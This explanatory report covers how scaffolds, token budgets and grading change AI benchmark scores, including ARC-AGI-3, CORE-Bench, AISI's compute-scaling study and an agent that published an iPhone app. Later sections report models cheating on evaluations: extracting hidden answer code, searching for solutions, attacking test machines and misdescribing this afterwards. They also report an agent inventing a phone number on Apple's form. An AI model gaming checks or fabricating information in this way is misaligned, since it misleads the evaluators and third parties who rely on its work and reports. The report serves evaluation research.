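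This can happen within a single level. One picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history holds about 42 pictures. The ARC-AGI-3 paper mentions a level that takes about 50 actions, so an agent playing it could lose access to its first moves before finishing.

The Standard harness lets Astra carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's context management, which determines what stays in the text the model reads. For Astra, this harness keeps the model's private reasoning (in a form that ARC Prize can't read) and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. OpenAI trains its models with both features and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex.

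OpenAI had already tried these two settings on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol wrote about a sixth as many tokens. It gives only one score for the two settings together, so the effect of each is unknown.

### Scores and costs at six levels of effort

OpenAI's models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they think before replying. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost on the semi-private games at each setting (costs here are rounded to the nearest $100):

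| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

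The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At max effort the gap between the harnesses is 36 points, and at high effort it is 45. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average, so the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% may well be due to chance. Chance does not explain the gap between the harnesses, which is at least 36 points in all six pairs of runs.

In the bottom row, the Provider Adapter raised the score by more than 60 points with effort set to "none". If that setting means that Astra did no private reasoning, there was none to retain, so the treatment of old history must have mattered a great deal by itself. Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low effort. Without private reasoning, it may have done more of its thinking in visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps.

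Better memory also made the runs cheaper, because Astra didn't have to keep working out the same things. The best Standard run cost about $475 per game and the best Provider Adapter run about $342. (ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game, before bonuses.) Across the public and semi-private games, the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast as the Standard runs. All twelve runs in the table cost more than $10,000, the maximum for one run under ARC Prize's testing policy.

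Several later models also score near the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to 20 November 2026, lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. It has a single column for ARC-AGI-3 and doesn't name the harness. Its figure for GPT-6, 99.95%, fits the Provider Adapter run, while its 7.78% for GPT-5.6 comes from the official scaffold of July, so part of the gap between the two scores comes from the new scaffold rather than progress in the model. TNW compared these scores in its launch coverage without mentioning the harness, as it admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

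### Which score to use

OpenAI's July argument against the official scaffold was about Sol, but it applies equally to Astra. A model that learned to rely on its earlier reasoning is at a disadvantage when the scaffold deletes that reasoning after every move. By this argument, 62.7% understates what Astra can do. The Provider Adapter gives Astra no hints about the games, since it preserves only what Astra has seen and written. Human testers could also remember their thinking from one move earlier.

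ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down, and that models from different companies should be compared through the same interface. TNW adds that the 99.9% score was achieved by an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model. But TNW also acknowledges that any developer can use the features involved, which weakens this objection.

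ARC Prize's paper made a stronger objection to scaffolds designed for particular games. The foundation had hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games, then tested the scaffolds on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one of them, but on another game it scored 0% either way. The gain came from a human-designed strategy that didn't carry over to the other game. This objection hardly applies to the Provider Adapter, which has general features and succeeded on games the public hasn't seen. The paper also predicted that providers would build the best general ideas from scaffolds into their own products.

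The 99.9% score better reflects what Astra can achieve with the features available to its customers. For comparing Astra with other models, the Standard scores are better, and on these GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. According to *Claude Opus 5* (2026), ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at high effort, so the closest comparison is with Astra's 54.8% at that setting.

The Standard harness tests how well a model keeps notes as well as how well it solves puzzles, and it probably lowers scores more for models that do most of their thinking in private. After OpenAI's July experiment, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, acknowledged that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue". He was willing to accept it "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", according to The Decoder. ARC Prize now plans to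 publish both scores, each labelled with its harness.

### CORE-Bench: from 42% to 95%

A shared scaffold can even put two models in the wrong order. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. To make the scores comparable, the benchmark's team ran every model in the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42%. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, then told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code. The team checked his results and published them in December 2025 as *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

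| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

The older Opus 4.1 beat Opus 4.5 by nine points with CORE-Agent but trailed it by 36 with Claude Code. The percentages fit a test of 45 tasks, so the nine points Opus 4.1 lost in the switch to Claude Code amount to four tasks and could be chance, but Opus 4.5 gained 16 tasks.

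The better scaffold again cost less. The leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists $168.99 for the CORE-Agent run, and its page on *Claude Code* lists $87.16 for the other. Neither figure includes the savings from caching, which lets a provider reuse text it has already processed.

The team doesn't know why the gap was so large. It suggests that Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work with Claude Code. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence of a similar effect, in which a provider's training lowers its model's performance in open-source scaffolds. The team also suggests that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

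Correcting the grading then raised Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%. The team had originally run each task three times by hand and accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval, a range meant to allow for small variations between runs. When all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding error. Other tasks had ambiguous instructions. The team marked Opus 4.5's answers to eight tasks as correct and removed one task because its dataset was no longer online.

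These corrections produce the 17% underestimate that Kirgis and colleagues attribute to strict grading. The figure is therefore in percentage points, and some of it comes from ambiguous instructions and a missing dataset. The counts are slightly inconsistent, since eight more passes would leave Opus 4.5 with one failure among the remaining 44 tasks, but the team reports two.

The team regraded only Opus 4.5's answers in Claude Code, so the 95% can't be compared with the other models' scores. The grading errors were easy to overlook when the team built the benchmark, because the best agents scored about 20% and rarely got far enough for strict grading to affect their scores. As agents improve, faulty grading can account for a growing share of their remaining failures.

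### Scaffold effects in other studies

Differences of 36 points are unusual. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench by up to 11%. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, pass rates differed by only 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, but tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. With Qwen, the scaffold Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used about 1.1 million.

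The small differences in pass rate are weak evidence that scaffolds don't matter, because each task is worth two points. The 8-point gap between Goose and OpenCode with MiniMax has a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 18 points. The paper's breakdown of failures lists 17 and 22 solved tasks for this pair, which would make the gap 10 points. Vats and Golev also gave all three scaffolds nearly the same instructions, which may have made them more alike than in ordinary use.

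In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared the effect of changing a model's scaffold with the variation between repeated runs in the same scaffold. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model only a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks in their SWE-bench set, changing the scaffold altered the result of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning an unchanged set-up. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

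They did find larger effects for particular models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two scaffolds, apparently because it didn't continue replies that had reached the output limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. Costs differed much less than the 40-fold gap in tokens. Liu and Han priced cached text separately, and the most expensive scaffold cost from less than 10% more than the cheapest to about four times as much, depending on the model.

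These results are compatible with Astra's two scores. Claude Code and OpenCode summarise a history that grows too long, while mini-SWE-agent keeps the whole history and ends the attempt when the model's context window is full. None of them drops old messages while the agent keeps working, as ARC Prize's official scaffold did in July, so comparing them can't show how much deleting old messages hurts an agent's performance.

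## Larger token budgets on seven benchmarks

An agent can run out of tokens and fail even when its scaffold suits it. Evaluators cap the tokens in each attempt to keep tests affordable.

In June 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which tested how much these caps lower scores. They compared up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with caps of 5 million to 100 million tokens. The effect ranged from almost nothing on a medical benchmark to about 12 points on two academic ones.

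### How a cap cuts off an attempt

An agent rereads its history at every step, and the budget counts what it reads, so token use grows much faster than the number of steps. If each step added 2,000 tokens to the history (an invented figure), the agent would use about 1 million tokens in 31 steps and about 10 million in 99. A budget ten times as large would therefore allow only about three times as many steps. Compaction slows this growth by summarising old history.

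Suppose a task takes 40 steps and an agent hits its cap of 1 million tokens at step 31. It scores zero, the same as an agent that never understood the task. An evaluator can tell the two apart by letting attempts run past that cap and recording how many tokens each has used when it succeeds. For example, if four of five attempts succeed, after 0.4, 1.5, 6 and 22 million tokens, the score is 20% with a cap of 1 million tokens, 60% with 10 million and 80% with 50 million.

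For benchmarks with pass-or-fail tasks, McFadyen and colleagues plotted score against token budget from κ, the number of tokens an attempt has used when it first produces a correct answer. The score at budget t is the share of attempts with κ ≤ t, so one set of long runs also gives the score at every smaller budget.

### Models, tasks and submissions

The main experiment used three generations of models from each of two companies: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six used the same simple scaffold on five benchmarks:

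- Terminal-Bench 2.0 (86 of its 89 command-line tasks);
- SWE-Bench Pro (100 software problems);
- FrontierMath (12 public problems in advanced mathematics);
- Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (100 expert questions from many fields);
- HealthBench Hard (100 medical conversations, which a language model marks against criteria written by physicians).

Each model made ten attempts at each task, for a total of about 24,000 attempts.

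McFadyen and colleagues changed the usual rules by raising the token budgets, compacting the history whenever it exceeded 130,000 tokens, and letting an agent submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the scaffold reported whether each answer was correct. In the other half, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. An attempt ended if the agent kept submitting the same answer, as judged by another model, with no other work in between.

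The team also reused results from two AISI cyber benchmarks. In a suite of 71 capture-the-flag exercises, ten models had up to 50 million tokens per attempt. (AISI's refusal study, which also used 71 exercises, had a limit of 2.5 million.) Five models had up to 100 million tokens for The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that Folkerts and colleagues had described in March 2026.

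### What the larger budgets added

The table shows the average gain across the six models on the main benchmarks. Where published budgets vary, McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain from the largest one.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
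| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath gain of 11.7 points is uncertain. It amounts to about one and a half of the 12 problems, and McFadyen and colleagues report a spread of 11 points around it. They also note that the newer models may have seen some of the public problems in training.

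The 1.3-point gain on Terminal-Bench probably understates how much the official limits lower scores. Terminal-Bench limits time rather than tokens, so the team estimated how many tokens its agents would have used by the time limit. The gain is measured from the upper estimate of 7.3 million tokens, which corresponds to a limit of 3.3 hours. The median task allows only 15 minutes, so most tasks get a smaller budget under the official rules.

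The gain on software is much larger when measured from a lower starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. AISI doesn't specify whether this is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. Either way, readers could conclude that budgets matter a great deal for software or hardly at all, depending on whether they saw only AISI's summary or only the table.

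HealthBench scores hardly changed with extra tokens from either starting point. AISI suggests that more computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. An agent answering a medical question has no such test. But McFadyen and colleagues caution that their scaffold or the model that marked the answers could also explain the flat scores.

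### Where the curves flattened

A curve that is still rising at the largest budget gives only a lower limit on what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues measured the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

slope = (score at cap − score at half the cap) / log10(2)

They called a curve flat if this slope was below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

By this standard, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the capture-the-flag exercises at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six had flattened within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, flattened earlier than the newer ones. On HLE, no model flattened before the usual budget. Without feedback, five of the six flattened between 64,000 and 5 million tokens, and only Opus 4.6 was still improving at the cap.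 SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

But the threshold is very low. Since log10(2) is about 0.3, a model counts as still improving if its score rises by 0.3 points over the last doubling. Two or three late successes among several hundred attempts are enough on Terminal-Bench, and one is enough on FrontierMath. These labels show that some attempts were still succeeding near the cap, but not that a larger budget would raise the score much.

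### Late successes in cyber tests

The evidence for late successes is strongest in cybersecurity. AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, each gave models much larger budgets than usual on a selection of their private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times as large as is typical in the field. Older models also improved, but less.

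About 8% of AISI's tasks were unsolved at 10 million tokens but solved at 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't solve them. AISI warns that its samples were too small for precise success rates, so the exact shape of the curves could change with more runs.

The Last Ones is a more extreme case. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the five models were still improving at the largest budget. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had stopped improving at a low level, apparently because it lacked the skill to go further. Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had also levelled off, but it was completing most of the steps on average. These results show that a model can fail a task on a small budget that it could complete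 on a larger one, but one task with five runs per model is too little to estimate how often that happens.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI compared the time people need for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. The data covered 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 capture-the-flag exercises. In both sets, the relationship was roughly a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^α, with α between about 0.7 and 1.0

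A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if the exponent is 1, and about 1.6 times as many if it is 0.7. A fixed token cap therefore stops agents on the longest tasks first.

AISI gives rough figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These fit the power law only loosely. A 40-hour week is 2,400 minutes, so with an exponent of at most 1, a week's task would take at most 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. If the week's task takes a billion tokens, the one-minute task must take more than 400,000, rather than thousands. The data also leave out tasks that no agent solved within its budget, which may make the fitted line less steep than the true relationship.

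The token budget also has a large effect on time horizons. For its cyber tasks, AISI uses an 80% time horizon, a stricter version of METR's 50% measure. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimate for current frontier models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

If tokens were the only constraint, the power law implies that 20 times the budget would have lengthened the horizon by at least 20 times, not seven. So the cap hid a lot of capability, but the agents must also have failed long tasks for other reasons, such as mistakes they couldn't recover from.

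The token budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A time horizon that doubles every five months at the smaller budget would double about every three months at the larger one.

### Whether newer models gain more

McFadyen and colleagues split progress between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it uses on those tasks, and reliability is how often it solves them. The table shows the estimated difference between the oldest and newest model on each benchmark for a task of average difficulty, calculated from the team's regression results.

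| Benchmark | Reach | Output tokens per solution | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | +49 points | 75% fewer | +22 points |
| FrontierMath | +63 points | No clear change | +61 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +25 points | 33% fewer | +15 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | No clear change | +22 points |
| HealthBench Hard | +10 points | 49% fewer | No clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | 19% fewer | +10 points |

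Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks and usually solved them more reliably. They also used fewer tokens on four of the six, but McFadyen and colleagues consider this the less consistent part of the progress. A low fixed cap on tokens would show most of the improvement if newer models only did the same work with fewer tokens, but it can miss tasks that become solvable only after a long attempt.

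In its summary, AISI goes further and says that newer models benefit disproportionately from additional compute. The paper clearly supports this on only three benchmarks. On the capture-the-flag exercises, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, newer models gained more points from each tenfold increase in tokens once they had begun to solve tasks. On HLE, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, release date was only weakly linked to the size of this gain. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on about 10–30% of individual tasks, depending on the suite.

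### A straight line and where it ends

On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of points. This relationship is called log-linear:

score = a + b × log10(budget)

Here b is the gain from a tenfold increase in the budget, and a doubling adds about 0.3 × b.

AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The second budget is 25 times the first, and log10(25) is 1.40, so b = 25 / 1.40 = 17.9 points. With the budget in millions of tokens, a = 5 − 17.9 × log10(2) = −0.4. The formula then predicts:

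- 17.5% at 10 million tokens;
- 35% at 100 million tokens;
- 53% at 1 billion tokens.

Each doubling of the token budget adds 5.4 points, so the same gain takes 2 million more tokens at a budget of 2 million and 50 million more at a budget of 50 million.

The line can't continue forever in either direction. It gives a negative score below about 1 million tokens and passes 100% at about 410 billion. Real curves have to flatten before that point, and many flatten much earlier, as the HealthBench results show.

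The power law helps explain why the line can be straight in the middle. If a benchmark has as many tasks that need 1 to 2 million tokens as tasks that need 10 to 20 million, each doubling of the budget lets the agent solve a similar number of additional tasks. The gains shrink when few solvable tasks remain, and stop when none do. A straight line up to 50 million tokens doesn't show how many tasks the agent can't solve at any budget.

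Training may also limit how far larger token budgets help. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes methods that improve performance only up to the most computation used per task in training from methods that keep working beyond it. He believes the second kind is more recent and that AI companies are still mastering it. If so, one model's curve doesn't reliably predict where the next model's curve will level off.

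### Reporting a curve in place of one number

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report scores over a range of budgets and compare models at matched budgets. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, makes the same proposal in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML. He argues that single scores obscure trends in capability and safety, and that companies' preparedness frameworks (their rules for handling dangerous capabilities) should account for realistic use with a lot of computation.

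Readers often can't tell what token budget was used to get a score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources for these benchmarks, including papers, company announcements and leaderboards. They found that 69% listed no token limit, 77% listed no time limit and 46% didn't specify how many answers the model could submit.

A curve can also help an evaluator choose a budget. Irregular proposes calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at very small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as more attempts finish, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to agents that have already made a fatal mistake. The budget with the lowest cost per success doesn't necessarily reveal the most capability, since the rarest and hardest successes may require larger budgets.

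In a 2026 note on ways to measure agents, METR says that if a score levels off at a modest cost, reporting it at one budget above that point loses little. If the score keeps rising, the evaluator needs a measure that includes the returns to further spending. A low cap can still be useful for telling models apart. METR quotes AISI's explanation that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates on its cyber tasks were too high for it to calculate time horizons.

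METR also describes several difficulties in measuring the curve:

- An agent that expects to work for a week may choose a different strategy from one that expects to work for a day. Reading the one-day score off a week-long run may therefore underestimate what the agent would do with a one-day limit. METR doesn't know how large this effect is.
- Checking the agent's progress partway through a run can be expensive.
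- The curve depends on the scaffold and on how the evaluator divides the budget between tasks. An equal share for each task gives a different curve from giving more to the hard ones.
- The horizontal axis should include all costs, such as the computers that run an agent's experiments, and not only its tokens.

The first difficulty applies to McFadyen and colleagues' method, because they took the scores at small budgets from long runs. If the agents would have worked faster under a tight limit, the gains from larger budgets are somewhat smaller than they appear.

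METR has itself tried to use full curves, by estimating an agent's expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as people who spend the same amount. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 per run. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but METR checked carefully and found that their gains were random noise.

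### Repeated answers and guessing

A larger budget lets an agent submit more answers, some of which may be right by luck. An agent can't fail a four-option multiple-choice question if it may keep answering and learns each time whether it was right. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from HLE for this reason. Guessing is much less of a concern on the capture-the-flag exercises, where the answer is a long hidden string, or on software tasks, where the code has to pass a set of tests.

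Extra submissions raised scores on all five main benchmarks, with gains ranging from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on HLE. On HLE, the gain was 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct and 9 without it. Some of this difference may come from ruling out wrong answers one by one, which someone without the answer key can't do. Feedback is more realistic in hacking or programming, where an agent can often test whether an attack or a program works.

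Even without feedback, an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, but a user who receives a dozen different answers to an exam question doesn't know which one to trust. When the team counted only the first answer or only the last, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, and didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro. Larger budgets had the same effects under either rule, so lucky extra answers don't explain the gains in the first table.

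McFadyen and colleagues also split one large budget across ten separate attempts. The share of tasks with at least one success rose from 42% to 61% on HLE and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. The gains on the other three benchmarks were 3 to 6 points. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did better with one long attempt.

The language model that marked HLE is unlikely to have caused the increase there. When its marks were checked against those of two stronger models, it had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers and rejected 22 of 184 correct ones. Its marks on HealthBench were much noisier. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in both directions cancel out on average. But the marker is more likely to have overrated the highest-scoring of ten attempts than an average one, so part of the HealthBench increase could be noise.

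### Cheating as a source of inflated scores

A larger token budget also gives an agent more opportunity to cheat. As a made-up example, suppose an agent can't solve a task honestly but has a 1% chance of finding a shortcut past the grader in every million tokens. Its success rate would be about 2% with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 39% with 50 million. A success rate that rises with the budget therefore isn't evidence of skill unless somebody has checked how the agent succeeded.

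METR (2026) found that cheating made its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol almost unusable. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Besides the two time horizons already mentioned, METR calculated a third by leaving the cheating attempts out:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
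|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

As with refusals, counting every such attempt as a failure can underestimate the agent, which might have solved the task honestly. When METR excluded these attempts, it had no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

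METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It believed, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that the model was not far beyond the existing state of the art. That is evidence against the highest figure, but it doesn't settle whether 11 or 71 hours is more accurate.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests. AISI counted any action outside the task's scope or against its rules, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the machine that ran the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation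 (CAISI) searched its old transcripts and found models that had cheated successfully on programming and cyber benchmarks.

An attempt to cheat doesn't always raise the score. AISI's staff review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and they believe that no successful cheating has gone unnoticed in those results. They can't be certain, because their automatic monitor misses some cases and the models' own accounts are unreliable. When asked about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

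So there is some assurance that the late successes in the cyber curves are real. McFadyen and colleagues describe no similar review of the 24,000 attempts on their five main benchmarks. This doubt applies more to the gains on the software tasks, where an agent has tools and a test program to exploit, than to those on HLE, where the models had no tools and could only submit an answer.

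## An agent publishes an iPhone app: what one assisted success shows

In the earlier cases, most evaluators tried to fix a fault and rerun a benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues instead gave an agent one long real-world task, building an iPhone app and publishing it in Apple's App Store, and stood by to help if something unrelated to the task blocked it. This was the first experiment of CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project that aims to run open-world evaluations regularly.

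To publish an app, a developer has to set up signing certificates, prepare screenshots and a description, put a privacy policy on a public web page, answer compliance questions and satisfy Apple's reviewers. Researchers had studied these steps much less than coding, and the team was more interested in them, so it asked for a simple app. The run would succeed if the app ended up in the store. The team also counted how often a person had to step in.

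### From dry runs to the App Store

The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that can operate a browser and work on a task for days. It had GitHub, Gmail and Apple developer accounts, and a virtual Mac that it could control through the command line or by looking at the screen and clicking. The team kept most of OpenClaw's default settings but added a subagent that checked the agent's output and woke it every five minutes. The set-up took about eight hours of work and $50.

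The team told the agent that this was an evaluation and that avoidable requests for help would count against it. It could ask for help with some obstacles, such as CAPTCHAs, without penalty, because the team feared it might otherwise get stuck rather than ask. An agent that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual, which is a serious problem for tests of honesty or safety. Kapoor and colleagues consider it a smaller problem here, since an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can publish one, whether or not it knew about the test.

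The experiment then went as follows:

1. The team did two dry runs to find and fix bugs in the scaffold. These stopped before any contact with Apple's review process, to keep test apps out of the queue.
2. In the full run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app.
3. The agent checked the app's status while it waited for Apple, which took ten days to approve it.
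4. A member of the team approved the release, and the app went live.

The run cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. The agent spent the rest checking whether Apple had replied. These checks cost $35 an hour at first. The agent then began, unprompted, to delegate them to subagents and keep shorter memory files, which cut the cost to $3 an hour. At $35 an hour, a $1,000 budget would have run out after little more than a day of waiting, so a benchmark with that cap could have failed an agent that had done nearly all of its work.

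### The five interventions

The team stepped in five times. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four interventions to Apple's requirements or the team's own set-up, and one to the agent. They don't number the causes of those four, so the table divides them according to the most natural reading of their account.

| Obstacle | What a person did | Likely result with nobody there to help |
|---|---|---|
| macOS blocks simulated clicks on sensitive dialogs, such as two-factor authentication | Approved the dialog | Failure, unless the designers had arranged access in advance |
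| The agent needed someone to log in to the Apple developer account | Logged in | Failure, for the same reason |
| OpenClaw's background process crashed | Restarted it | Failure, unless the rules allowed a restart |
| A person had to approve the public release | Approved it | Failure if the grader looked for the app in the store, success if Apple's approval was enough |
| The agent couldn't find credentials that the team had given it | Suggested reusing them | Probably failure, because the agent would have waited for a reply |

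The same attempt would almost certainly have scored zero if it had run unattended and without special preparation. But a careful benchmark designer could have avoided much of the problem by restarting crashed software and counting Apple's approval as success. The experiment therefore shows how much a benchmark without these precautions could underestimate this agent, but not how much a well-designed one would.

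Kapoor and colleagues admit that classifying the crash as an infrastructure failure was a judgment call. The crash is incidental to what Claude Opus 4.6 can do, but a developer who wants to leave OpenClaw running for ten days would reasonably count it as a failure of the product.

The lost credentials are the hardest of the five to classify. When the agent asked for help, a team member suggested reusing the credentials and completing the two-factor check. The agent searched its memory but never tried to sign in. Instead, it found a key for Apple's developer interface still stored in a hidden folder and used it to resume checking the app's status. Kapoor and colleagues interpret this as a lapse of memory rather than a missing ability, because the agent recovered after someone prompted it.

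That reading is generous, because keeping track of things over many days is part of publishing an app, and the agent had access to the key before it asked for help. Nobody knows whether it would have found the key without the suggestion. The team could have tested this by restoring the agent to the same point and leaving its request unanswered.

### An invented phone number and a broken switch

The agent made up a phone number for Apple's form, choosing one reserved for fictional use, although it had asked the team for help with the credentials. Apple approved the app anyway, and the team discovered the fake number only when it reviewed the logs later.

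The team's instructions were meant to elicit the agent's full ability, but they may also have encouraged it to deceive Apple. An agent that expects to lose marks for asking unnecessary questions has a reason to fill in missing information itself. Kapoor and colleagues now recommend that a second agent monitor such runs as they happen.

The app also had a sound switch that did nothing, and its App Store screenshot had formatting errors. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment couldn't test how the agent would respond to a rejection.

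A grader that checked only whether the app was in the store would have missed all of this. The headline result, one avoidable intervention, also leaves out the phone number, because nobody intervened over it. The team counts two errors in the essay that accompanied the paper. Close reading showed that the agent was not to blame for most of the interventions, but it also uncovered faults in what had looked like a clean success.

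### Why test the best case

Kapoor and colleagues wanted to know whether Apple should prepare for large numbers of apps submitted by agents. Today's average success rate predicts this poorly, because someone will fix the bugs in the scaffold, prices will fall and a newer model may not lose its credentials. The team told Apple's product security staff about the experiment four weeks before publishing the results.

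Spam is a good example because a spammer doesn't need a reliable agent. If each submission costs $25, a published app costs $500 on average when one in twenty submissions succeeds, and $50 when one in two does. These figures leave out the cost of waiting for Apple, which a spammer could cut by checking less often. The spammer would pay for the set-up work only once and could spread that cost over thousands of apps. Even a low success rate might therefore be worth exploiting.

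The argument's weak point is the step from "possible with help" to "soon common". That step is convincing when the obstacle is a crashed scaffold or a forgotten password, but less convincing for two-factor authentication, which Apple deliberately protects against simulated clicks. A better model won't necessarily get past that protection, and Apple could add other obstacles. If a person has to approve a login for every new account, a spammer still needs people, although far fewer than would be needed to build the apps.

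Best-case results are also useful for only some practical decisions. A company that wants to delegate its App Store submissions needs to know how often the agent will finish, how often it will invent information and how much staff time it will require. An average over ordinary attempts is the right measure for that company.

### How much one success proves

Let p be the chance that this agent would publish an app in a fresh run with the same set-up and the same help. If p were below 5%, a success in the only full run would have been less than a one-in-twenty event. The one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on p is therefore 5%. If all of n independent runs succeed, the bound is:

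lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

| Successful runs, with no failures | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |

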